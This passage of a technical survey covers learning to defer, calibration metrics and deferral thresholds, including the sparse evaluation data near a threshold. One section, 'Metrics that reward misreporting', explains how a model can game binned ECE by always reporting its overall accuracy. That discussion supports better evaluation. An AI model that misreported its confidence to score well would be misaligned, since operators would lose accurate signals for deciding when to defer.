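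Learning to defer accounts for the recipient during training. Each training case needs an input, the correct answer and the recipient's answer. The method trains a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to pass the case to the recipient. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the standard version, which follows 2020 work by Mozannar and Sontag. This version adds no penalty for deferring, so the best rejector defers whenever the recipient is at least as likely to be right as the classifier.

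Training treats "defer" as one more option beside the possible answers. The model divides a total share of 1 among all the options, and the loss for each case is

loss = −log s(correct answer) − [1 if the recipient was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer),

where s is an option's share. The first term raises the share of the correct answer, and the second raises the share of "defer" on cases the recipient got right. At run time the system takes the option with the largest share.

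The larger share marks the better choice, but the shares aren't probabilities of being correct. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability p and the recipient with probability h, the loss is lowest when their shares are p/(1 + h) and h/(1 + h). With p = 0.9 and h = 0.8, the shares are 0.50 and 0.44. An operator who read 0.44 as the recipient's accuracy and subtracted the cost of a review would set a threshold far too low. The operator first has to recover h from the recipient's share, s(defer), using h = s(defer)/(1 − s(defer)).

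### What has to be calibrated

With a fallible recipient, the system needs good estimates of both its own chance of being right and the recipient's. The recipient's estimate has to be accurate for each case, not just on average. In the example with two kinds of question, agents are right 84% of the time overall, so an estimate of 0.84 for every question at confidence 0.75 is calibrated. But that estimate gives a threshold of 0.74, so the assistant answers every question and loses 1.3 on each delivery question it should have passed to an agent.

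Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. Suppose the rejector's estimate of h matches the recipient's average accuracy within certain groups of cases, and there are no ties. Then the rejector makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the recipient is better with cases where the classifier is better. The groups need to be fine only where the better of the two changes from case to case.

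The requirement may be impossible to meet if the human knows something the system doesn't. For example, an agent might see a customer's account history, which makes the agent almost certain to be right on some questions but doesn't help on others that look identical to the assistant. The rejector can't tell these questions apart, so it can use only the agent's average accuracy over what the history might contain. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this does no harm only if the hidden information never changes who is more likely to be right.

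An organisation could combine both answers into one prediction instead of choosing between them, but this can also harm calibration. Nalisnick and colleagues simulated a human and a model, each calibrated within its own groups of cases. They combined the model's probabilities with a single answer from the human, which carries much less information than the human's full set of probabilities. The result stayed calibrated within the model's groups, but within the human's groups its ECE was 0.09 when the human and model shared information and 0.14 when they didn't.

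Calibrating a model better doesn't always improve the combination of its output with a human's answer. In a test on 28,997 human classifications of photographs, researchers adjusted an image classifier's temperature and combined its output with the human answers. The combination was most accurate when the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, although better-calibrated versions were available. Their formula assumes that the human's answer and the model's output are independent given the true label, so it counts some of the evidence twice when both are based on the same picture. In another test, a simulated human who knew only a patient's age, sex and the position of a skin lesion worked best with the best-calibrated classifier.

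### When the reviewer gets tired

A recipient's accuracy can also change over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. If a reviewer's overall accuracy fell that much, the right threshold would fall by 0.11 by late morning.

They trained a rejector to follow such changes and tested it on small photographs, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over a session. The team's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with a rejector that ignored time. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Hiding the reviewers' recent results from the rejector lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points,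 so most of the benefit came from knowing in advance when accuracy usually drops, which works only for a reviewer who tires in a familiar pattern.

### Limited reviewer capacity

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, the operator should send the ones where review helps most. The gain in accuracy from reviewing a case is h − p, which can be small even when the answer is probably wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them with planted errors, when only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by risk, severity and ease of correction sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors sent by the first ranking, compared with about 102 of those sent by the second.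 The share of wrong answers left uncorrected was 88.1% with the first ranking and 71.6% with the second.

The size of that gain is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the type of planted error determined both how easy the ranking assumed it was to correct and, largely, whether a review could correct it. The fuller ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were often the hardest to correct.

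When deferred cases wait in a queue, the effective cost of a review is no longer fixed. Each new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it, and it may delay those that come later. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add this expected delay to the price of the review. Their experts are always right, so the threshold is

t = 1 − (review cost + expected cost of added delay)/C_e.

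The main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. One question arrives in every round, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. Without a queue, the threshold would be 0.75. But even a case that arrives when the queue is empty waits an average of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9 rounds. This adds 0.056 to the penalty for deferring and lowers the threshold to at most 0.69. With three cases already waiting, the average wait is 4/0.35 − 1, or about 10.4 rounds, which adds 0.31 and lowers the threshold to at most 0.44. As the queue grows, less accurate answers become worth giving without review. If the experts were right only 90% of the time, the threshold would drop by roughly another 0.1.

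As the queue grows and shrinks, the threshold moves through much of the middle of the scale, so the system needs accurate estimates across that range, not just near one threshold. Saketos and colleagues tested this with small Qwen models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as confidence. On two sets of mathematics questions, agreement was informative, and a policy that treated it as calibrated did about as well as their main method, which learned the true accuracies from expert reviews. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly changed with agreement below 100%, and unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. Treating agreement as calibrated on these questions led to 20 to 65 times the regret of their best learning method, even though both policies took the queue into account.

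## Which metrics measure calibration where decisions are made?

Expected calibration error (ECE) gives a gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight wherever it occurs on the confidence scale. Suppose two models each have 0.97 confidence on 80% of their questions and are right on 97% of those. On the remaining 20%, Model A has 0.55 confidence and is right 65% of the time, while Model B has 0.92 confidence and is right 82% of the time. Both gaps are 0.10, so both models have an ECE of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

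With the support assistant's prices (10 for an error, 1 for a review), the threshold is 0.9. Model A defers its doubtful 20%, which is the cheaper choice, so its miscalibration adds no cost. Model B answers its doubtful 20%, which adds 10 × (0.9 − 0.82) = 0.8 to the cost of each, or 0.16 per question across all its questions. Model B costs 0.60 per question in total and Model A costs 0.44, even though Model B's answers are right more often (94.0% against 90.6%).

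### Cutoff calibration error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a metric that compares confidence with accuracy over ranges of confidence instead of at single values:

cutoff calibration error = the largest value of |E[(Y − f) × 1{f in I}]| over all intervals I.

Here f is the confidence on a case, Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and 1{f in I} keeps only the cases whose confidence lies in the interval I. The gap for one interval is the difference between the sum of its confidences and its number of right answers, divided by the number of cases in the whole sample. The metric is the largest absolute gap over all intervals.

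If confidence comes from token probabilities with many decimal places, no two test cases share a confidence level. Evaluators can then estimate ECE only by grouping cases into bins, and the result depends on the bins they choose. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this difficulty is fundamental, because any method that guarantees a low ECE from a finite sample, whatever the data look like, must usually return a step function, which rules out Platt scaling. The problem doesn't arise for a model that uses only a few distinct confidence levels, as many language models do when they state a percentage.

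An interval, by contrast, pools many cases, so chance errors average out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n labelled cases is within (20 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n of the true cutoff calibration error. This bound is very cautious because it covers every interval and every possible distribution. It requires about 1.26 million cases to guarantee an error below 0.02 with 95% probability. A single interval chosen in advance requires far fewer. With 1,000 labelled cases, the standard error for Model B's answers at 0.9 and above is about 0.007, small enough to detect a gap of 0.02.

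A low cutoff calibration error also limits how much better decisions could be if the stated confidence were adjusted. At any threshold, replacing the confidence with a monotone function of it can lower the average loss by at most twice the cutoff calibration error times the loss from an error. For Model B the limit is 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4 per question, and the actual regret is 0.16. The ECE bound described earlier also covers non-monotone rules, such as one that answers at 0.92, defers at 0.94 and answers again at 0.96. Rossellini and colleagues consider such rules an unrealistic standard, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

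Another alternative to ECE, distance from calibration, measures how far a model's confidence would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. It too can be estimated from samples, and it changes only slightly when confidence changes slightly. This makes it a poor guide to decisions, because a slight change in confidence can move a case across the threshold. Suppose the earlier system, which defers all its right answers and gives all its wrong ones, reports 0.749 on the right answers, which make up 75% of the total, and 0.751 on the wrong ones. Moving each confidence by 0.001, to 0.75, would make the system calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But its cutoff calibration error is about 0.19 and its ECE is about 0.38.

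Distance from calibration is closely related to smooth calibration error. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a low smooth calibration error implies low regret for decision makers who add random noise to the confidence before acting on it. This guarantee is weaker, though, because an error of ε limits regret only to the order of √ε.

### From every threshold to one

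Cutoff calibration error covers decisions at every possible threshold, so it is 0.02 for both models, even though Model A's error comes from an interval around 0.55 and Model B's from an interval around 0.92. An operator who knows that the threshold is 0.9 can instead calculate the gap on the interval from 0.9 to 1 alone, where it is 0 for Model A and 0.02 for Model B. Model B's average confidence on the questions it answers is 0.96, so the operator would expect 4% of those answers to be wrong, but 6% are.

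This simpler check can miss errors that cancel, as they do in the earlier example of an assistant that is overconfident at 0.92 and equally underconfident at 0.94. The operator can find the resulting losses by calculating what a different threshold would save. Raising the threshold from t to b changes the decision only for cases with confidence between them, and saves

C_e × E[(t − Y) × 1{t ≤ f < b}],

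where C_e is the cost of an error. For a lower threshold a, the saving is C_e × E[(Y − t) × 1{a ≤ f < t}]. The largest saving over all choices of a and b is the system's regret compared with the best single threshold. For Model A it is zero. For Model B, raising the threshold to 0.95 saves 0.16 per question, and for the assistant whose errors cancelled, raising it to 0.93 saves 0.15. On a small sample, some threshold will always appear to save money by chance, so the operator should pick the new threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure the saving on another.

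### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit, which Mishra and colleagues used for statins, includes the value of correct decisions as well as the harm from wrong ones. For deferral,

net benefit at t = share of cases answered correctly − share answered wrongly × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 0.9, t/(1 − t) is 9, so one wrong answer cancels the benefit of nine right ones. This matches the assistant's payoffs, measured in reviews. A right answer saves one review, while a wrong answer saves one but does harm equal to ten, a net loss of nine. Net benefit is therefore the saving per case, in reviews, compared with deferring everything.

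A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The table gives points on the curves for both models.

| Threshold | Right answers cancelled by one error | Net benefit, Model A | Net benefit, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Model B is better at thresholds below 0.82 because it is more accurate. Between 0.82 and 0.92 it is worse, because it answers questions it should defer. Above 0.92 it defers them too, and the models tie.

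Net benefit alone doesn't show how much of the difference between two models comes from calibration. At 0.7 both models make the right decisions, and Model A trails only because it gets fewer questions right. At 0.9 Model B could reach 0.56 with a higher threshold, so miscalibration explains its whole shortfall of 0.16. Reporting both the actual net benefit and the best that recalibration could achieve separates the effect of calibration from that of accuracy.

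*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) proves that net benefit and average decision loss are linearly related at a fixed threshold, so comparing models by either metric always selects the same one. Averaged over several thresholds, the two metrics can select different models because they weight the thresholds differently.

### Weighting the thresholds

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the model reports the true probability. The most familiar are the Brier score, which is the mean of (f − Y)², and log loss, which is the mean of −ln f for right answers and −ln(1 − f) for wrong ones. Both are weighted averages of decision losses over all thresholds.

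To see why, take the cost of an error as 1 and compare a system with one that knows which of its answers are right. Giving a wrong answer loses t, because a review would have cost only 1 − t. Deferring a right answer loses the price of the review, 1 − t. A system with confidence f answers at every threshold up to f and defers at every higher one. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, its losses add up to

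- ∫ t dt from 0 to f = f²/2 if the answer is wrong
- ∫ (1 − t) dt from f to 1 = (1 − f)²/2 if the answer is right.

Each of these is half the corresponding Brier score. Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) before integrating gives log loss instead, which puts much more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

The Brier score is 0.071 for Model A and 0.055 for Model B. Lower is better, so the score ranks Model B higher, even though Model B is more expensive at the operator's threshold of 0.9. The ranking is right at most thresholds, but most thresholds are irrelevant to this operator. Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score in medicine for the same reason in 2017, arguing that it gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider.

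Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, respond by averaging only over the thresholds that might apply. The calculation is simple. For a range from a to b, every confidence below a becomes a, every confidence above b becomes b, and the rest stay as they are. The average loss is then

[mean of (Y − f′)² − mean of (Y − Y′)²] / (2(b − a)),

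where f′ and Y′ are the confidence and the outcome after this adjustment. With a range of 0.85 to 0.95, the average loss is 0.035 for Model A and 0.047 for Model B, so the ranking now agrees with the costs. The bounded score is still proper, but it is indifferent to changes outside the range. A model gains nothing by reporting 0.99 instead of 0.97.

Flores and colleagues show the same reversal on real data. Doctors recommend tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, to women whose estimated risk is above a threshold, but the recommended threshold varies from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four prediction models, one of which they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best bounded score between 1.66% and 3%, 0.00055 against 0.00066.

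Other common metrics also imply a choice of thresholds. Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5, where giving a wrong answer and withholding a right one are equally bad. For a calibrated model, AUROC averages losses over thresholds drawn from the model's distribution of scores. Two models with different distributions are therefore evaluated at different thresholds, and neither set depends on how bad each kind of error is for the operator. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. More than half of the papers on binary classification at two of the conferences reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported proper scoring rules.

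### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, apply threshold averaging to language models that can answer or abstain. Their Behavioral Alignment Score gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and then averages over all thresholds with equal weight. A model with confidence s answers whenever t is at most s, so its score on one question is

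- ∫ 1 dt from 0 to s = s if the answer is right
- ∫ −t/(1 − t) dt from 0 to s = s + ln(1 − s) if the answer is wrong.

The second result follows because −t/(1 − t) equals 1 − 1/(1 − t). If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is zero when s = p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

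At a confidence of 0.6, a right answer scores 0.6 and a wrong one scores 0.6 + ln 0.4, or −0.32. At 0.99, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62. Raising confidence from 0.6 to 0.99 therefore increases the reward by about two thirds but multiplies the penalty by more than eleven.

These values average the net benefit over all thresholds with equal weight, and this weighting has a large effect on them. The table shows them recalculated for an operator whose threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7 and for one whose threshold is between 0.85 and 0.95.

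| Thresholds, equally weighted | Right at 0.6 | Wrong at 0.6 | Right at 0.99 | Wrong at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.60 | −0.32 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.50 | −0.62 | 1.00 | −1.55 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −9.99 |

In the standard score, about 61% of the penalty for a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence comes from thresholds above 0.9. An operator with a threshold of 0.6 loses the same amount from a wrong answer at 0.7 as from one at 0.99, but the standard score's penalty is more than seven times as large at 0.99.

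The Brier score also weights thresholds equally, but its penalty never exceeds 1 because it fixes the loss from an error and varies the loss from a review. The Behavioral Alignment Score instead fixes the loss from a review at 1, so the loss from an error at threshold t is 1/(1 − t), which exceeds 10 at a tenth of thresholds and 100 at a hundredth. Flores and colleagues similarly object to averaging net benefit because it holds the benefit of a correct decision constant even when people value it differently. For deferral, fixing the loss from a review is reasonable if that loss is about the same everywhere but the loss from an error varies widely.

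The penalty is infinite for a wrong answer at a confidence of 1, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty then scores −8.21. With a cap of 0.999, it would score −5.91. The choice of cap can therefore make a large difference to the score of a model whose stated confidence is often 1.

Wu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to the threshold t and to t². For GPT-4o on competition mathematics, the score fell from −5.06 with equal weights to −9.51 and −13.61. In this small test, the weights changed the size of the differences between the three models but not their ranking on any of the three question sets. A ranking can still depend on the weights, as with Model A and Model B. Model B has the higher standard score, 0.78 against 0.75, but the lower net benefit at 0.9.

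### Disagreements between metrics

The larger *Chinese Decision* models deferred better, but their ECE over the whole benchmark rose with size, from 0.27% to 0.64% to 1.00%. The Brier score improved from 0.224 to 0.213 to 0.191, and log loss improved too. The area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, improved from 3.40% to 3.08% to 2.52%. Here the proper scores put the models in the same order as the deferral results did, while ECE reversed that order.

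After temperature scaling, the smallest model's overall ECE was 0.28%, partly because errors in different subjects cancelled. The model was overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions but underconfident by 1.1 points on medical ones and 2.0 points on financial ones, and cases from all the subjects shared the same confidence bins. Within each subject, its ECE was between 1.1% and 4.0%. The largest released model had a lower ECE than the smallest in law, medicine and finance. An operator who handles only legal questions would learn little from the overall figure.

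Two models can also have nearly identical ECE and ranking but very different scores on another metric. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8% and similar areas under the risk-coverage curve, but Behavioral Alignment Scores of −2.97 and −1.26, respectively. Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence very close to 1. If the threshold is 0.9, a wrong answer does the same harm at 0.95 confidence as at 0.9999, so the gap between the two scores could greatly overstate the difference in harm to an operator. If the operator later raises the threshold to 0.99, Llama's extreme confidence would become a disadvantage.

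Differences in accuracy complicate comparisons further. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models on five question sets. The larger a model's advantage in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other model's (the two differences had a correlation of −0.67). To remove the effect of accuracy, they compared two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighted one model's answers to match the other's accuracy. These adjustments often reversed the ranking, 265 times across their models, metrics and ways of obtaining confidence.

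These adjustments can discount differences in ECE that matter for an operator's decisions. Suppose two models both report 0.95 on every question, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Yang and colleagues would say that the two models' confidence behaves identically and that the first has a lower ECE only because it makes fewer mistakes. But with a threshold of 0.9 and an error cost of 10, the first model has no regret and the second has a regret of 2 per question.

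Reweighting can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. A model that reports 0.9 on every question and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero. If an evaluator reweights its answers so that correct ones make up only 70% of the total weight, its ECE becomes 0.20. The adjusted scores are useful for studying how models express confidence on the same successes and failures, but they don't measure whether a model is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9.

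### What can be estimated from samples

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) study how much a decision maker could gain by recalibrating a model's confidence, taking the worst case over a broad class of loss functions. No finite sample is enough to estimate this gain if every recalibration function is allowed, so they ask which restrictions on the function make estimation possible.

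At a given threshold, a recalibration function affects decisions only through which original confidence levels it moves above the threshold. An increasing function always selects every level above some cut-off, and this set is simple enough that the gain from increasing functions can be estimated efficiently. Efficient estimation is also possible if the function crosses each threshold only a limited number of times. Requiring the function to be smooth, in the sense that it never changes faster than its input, doesn't help, because a smooth function can still cross the threshold any number of times by tiny amounts, and each crossing changes a decision.

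Gopalan and colleagues also strengthen the case for cutoff calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues showed that a low value limits the gain from recalibrating with increasing functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove a converse, that if this gain is at most ε, cutoff calibration error is at most of the order of √ε. The metric therefore can't be large when recalibration would hardly help at any threshold. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) extends the interval approach to problems with more than two outcomes and to other kinds of loss.

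The theory also supports isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method. With enough labelled cases, it produces a single set of confidences that performs almost as well at every threshold as the best increasing recalibration for that threshold. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, and Rossellini and colleagues construct a case in which it remains miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Isotonic regression may still be the worse choice when labels are few, since these guarantees apply to large samples.

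### Metrics that reward misreporting

Like the image classifier that reported 0.5 on every image, a model can reduce its ECE to nearly zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note. On a finite sample, this constant scores better on average than calibrated confidence that varies from case to case. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model spreads 1,000 cases evenly over ten bins. With 100 cases per bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and accuracy. If the model reports its overall accuracy every time, all 1,000 cases fall in one bin and the average gap is about 0.01. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) proves that binned errors can favour less informative models in this way.

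Researchers call a calibration metric truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected error it measures. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that earlier metrics fail this test on finite samples and introduces the averaged two-bin calibration error, which passes it for predictions with two possible outcomes. Deferral normally uses the model's confidence in its top answer out of several, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* shows that applying a truthful two-outcome metric to that confidence doesn't preserve truthfulness.

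Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, study forecasters who see each outcome before making the next prediction. They prove that no metric can be truthful in every case if it both limits the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts and gives a low error to someone who forecasts 50% for a series of fair coin tosses. This conflict arises because decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny misstatement can have a large effect on the measured error. The conflict largely disappears if small random variations keep the true probabilities from sitting exactly at a threshold. In that case, Qiao and Zhao obtain a nearly truthful metric by calculating the gap below each cut-off on random subsets of the forecasts.

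The risk of manipulation is greatest when a developer trains or selects a model to minimise the metric. An operator who evaluates a finished model has less reason to worry about this, but binned ECE can still make a model with coarse confidence scores look better than one with finer scores. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they score each case separately and give the best expected score for reporting the true probability.

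### Choosing a metric

If the threshold is known, the operator should measure the average cost at that threshold or, equivalently, the net benefit. This measure reflects everything that affects the decision, and the amount the operator could save by changing the threshold shows how much of the cost comes from miscalibration. If reviewers make mistakes at a constant rate, the same formulas apply with the lower threshold derived earlier, h − C_r/C_e.

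If the operator knows only a range for the threshold, the bounded Brier score can compare models with a single number. A decision curve over the same range is a useful check because it shows whether one model is better throughout. For Model A and Model B, a single score over the range 0.6 to 0.95 would hide a crossing at 0.82, so the operator would benefit from narrowing down the costs before choosing.

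When the threshold is unknown, as when a developer releases a model to many users, the ordinary Brier score measures average performance, and cutoff calibration error gives an upper limit on how much miscalibration can harm the user with the least favourable threshold. The Behavioral Alignment Score suits users whose reviews cost about the same but whose errors may be extremely expensive. ECE can still show where on the scale a model is miscalibrated if the developer publishes the individual bins and their sizes.

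None of these metrics applies directly when reviewers take a fixed number of cases regardless of the costs. If every review is equally likely to correct an error, the operator then needs only a good ranking of cases, and should compare models by their selective risk at the coverage that the reviewers' capacity allows.

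## Why is evaluation data thin near the threshold?

To measure losses at a threshold, an operator needs labelled cases with confidence close to it, but even a large test set can have very few. Suppose the support assistant's operator sets the threshold at 0.9 and labels 1,000 answers. Confidence is above 0.95 on 850 answers, below 0.85 on 110, and between 0.85 and 0.95 on 40. These 40 answers form the threshold band.

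If 32 of the 40 are correct, accuracy in the band is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/40), or about 6 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 92%. That range includes the 90% threshold, so the data aren't enough to determine whether to answer or defer. They still favour deferring, because answering costs 2.2 more per question than a review if accuracy is 68%, and saves only 0.2 if it is 92%.

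The assistant gives only the answers in the upper half of the band, where its confidence is above 0.9. If 20 of the 40 answers fall there and 16 of those are correct, the interval for the accuracy of the answers it gives runs from 62% to 98%.

The operator would not notice the problem from expected calibration error (ECE). If average confidence in the band is 0.90, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points, but the band holds only 4% of the answers, so the gap adds 0.004 to ECE.

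### Two kinds of shortage

When the threshold is in the middle of the scale, the operator has few cases near it. If the 110 lower answers are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.85, only 20 of them fall between 0.65 and 0.75.

When the threshold is 0.95 or 0.99, the operator has plenty of cases but few errors. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 because one error is as bad as 100 reviews. The assistant got 17 of the 850 answers with confidence above 0.95 wrong, and 5 of those errors are among the 500 answers above 0.99. Accuracy on the 500 is 99%, the break-even point, with a 95% interval from 97.7% to 99.7%. At the lower end, answering is worse than deferring by the equivalent of 1.3 reviews per answer, and at the upper end it is better by 0.7. This uncertainty affects half of all questions, while the band around 0.9 contains 4%. More mid-range cases wouldn't narrow the interval, because the estimate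 depends on the five errors above 0.99.

### Nearly solved benchmarks

A benchmark that a model has nearly solved yields few low-confidence answers and few errors. If a calibrated model is right on 97% of the questions, its average confidence is also 0.97, so at most 15% of its answers can have confidence of 0.8 or lower. A larger share would pull the average below 0.97 even if every other answer had confidence 1. The model also makes only 30 errors in 1,000 answers.

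It is less clear how many benchmarks are made up of easy questions. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks it studied as highly or very highly saturated, but this is not a count of benchmarks made up of easy questions. The paper's index measures whether the scores of the top five models are too close to tell apart, which can also happen when all five do badly. It also treats a test set of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, and this makes models harder to separate.

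*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It estimated the difficulty of individual questions on 11 benchmarks and found that even the hardest were relatively easy for the most advanced models. But newer benchmarks can be much harder. On *GIM* (2026), a set of 820 tasks that each draw on several kinds of reasoning, the strongest model tested got full marks on only about 39% of the prompts. A test set like this provides plenty of errors, but it provides mid-range cases only if the model fails the hard questions some of the time rather than every time.

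### Success on repeated attempts

Researchers can measure a language model's success rate on each question by asking it the same question many times. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that these rates closely follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions have success rates near 0 or 1 and few fall in between. The table shows the shares of questions that the formula implies.

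| Overall accuracy | Success rate below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 34% | 15% | 14% |
| 90% | 4% | 12% | 11% | 73% |
| 97% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 91% |

High accuracy therefore causes most of the thinning. At 50% accuracy, a third of the questions are still in the middle. Wang also found that success rates moved further towards the extremes as models improved, while very weak models often had a single peak. Wang fitted the curve to pooled attempts from models with similar accuracy. Pooling obscures differences in which questions each model can answer, so a single model may have fewer questions in the middle than the table shows.

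The intraclass correlation is 0 if every question has the same success rate and 1 if the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. Wang's formula gives exactly 0.5 at any accuracy. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated similar values, from 0.41 to 0.61, for two Llama 3 models that had made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. Success was concentrated on some problems but was far from all-or-nothing, and the models solved at least 98% of the problems at least once. These models date from 2024, and stronger models may be closer to all-or-nothing.

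Other studies found similar patterns, though they measured slightly different things. *Tests as Prompt* (2025) collected 160 solutions to each of its coding tasks from a range of models and found that most tasks had few failures, while a small cluster had almost only failures. *Zipbench* (2026) ran 20 models repeatedly on four benchmarks and found that each model's success rate was high on easy questions, dropped near a certain difficulty and then stayed low. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of 118 rules. Accuracy varied between rules about three times as much as chance would explain, and the best models answered every question correctly on many rules.

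Histograms like these exaggerate the extremes when they are based on few attempts per question. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of getting it right five times out of five, which would put the question at 100%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of how developers choose training questions by difficulty, used 128 attempts per question and still corrected for this noise. It found that labels were least reliable for questions near the cut-off, where the same question could pass in one evaluation and fail in the next.

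Repeating a question in the same words also misses the variation that comes from real users wording it differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, rewrote benchmark questions in several ways without changing their meaning. A typical model was right in some wordings and wrong in others on 55% of questions in TruthfulQA, 37% in MMLU (a broad set of exam questions), and 20% to 24% in two mathematics sets and a test of tool use. The share was only 6% in SimpleQA, where models failed most questions in every wording. These shares include questions answered correctly nine times in ten, so not all of them have middling success rates.

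In a smaller test, Faghih and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA question. One answer was right and the other wrong in 6.6% of pairs when the question was worded identically, and in 17.2% when it was worded differently. A study that only resamples a fixed prompt will therefore find fewer questions that get both right and wrong answers than users would.

Even perfectly measured success rates wouldn't show how a model's confidence scores are distributed. The earlier image classifier is right half the time and reports 0.5 on every image. If it always gets the same images right, its success rate on each image is 0 or 1, but its confidence is always in the middle of the scale. A model that gives the same wrong answer on every attempt has a success rate of 0, but a confidence score based on agreement between its answers would be 1. U-shaped success rates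 therefore make it possible, but not certain, that few cases have mid-range confidence.

### Ambiguous questions and real use

Benchmark designers may also reduce the number of mid-range cases when they choose questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that they typically pick clearly answerable questions with verifiable answers. If ambiguous questions are the ones that models get right only some of the time, leaving them out would remove mid-range cases. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't support its argument with a measurement. A direct test would compare models' success rates on a pool of questions before and after designers removed the ambiguous ones.

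Some flawed questions are among the hardest instead. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a set of questions from professional finance exams, all 17 models failed the same 188 questions. Of these, 141 (75%) lacked some of the context needed to answer them. Removing them would leave fewer of the hardest questions without affecting those of middling difficulty. All 17 models also chose the same wrong option on 41 questions, which may overlap with the 141. This could reflect a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key. Mistakes in the key matter most at high thresholds. If two of the assistant's five errors above 0.99 were actually correct, its error rate there would fall from 1.0% to 0.6%, and answering would become clearly better than deferring.

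Evidence that test sets are easier than real use is also indirect. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six models on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling, with questions about its theory and questions that apply the theory to a case. All six models were right on 58.8% of the theory questions and all six were wrong on 4.6%. For the case questions, those figures were 25.3% and 13.2%. The models therefore disagreed on 37% of the theory questions and 62% of the case questions. If users mostly bring cases and the test set is mostly theory, the test set will understate how often models are unsure. But disagreement between models isn't the same as one model succeeding half the time, and Bazi is very different from customer support.

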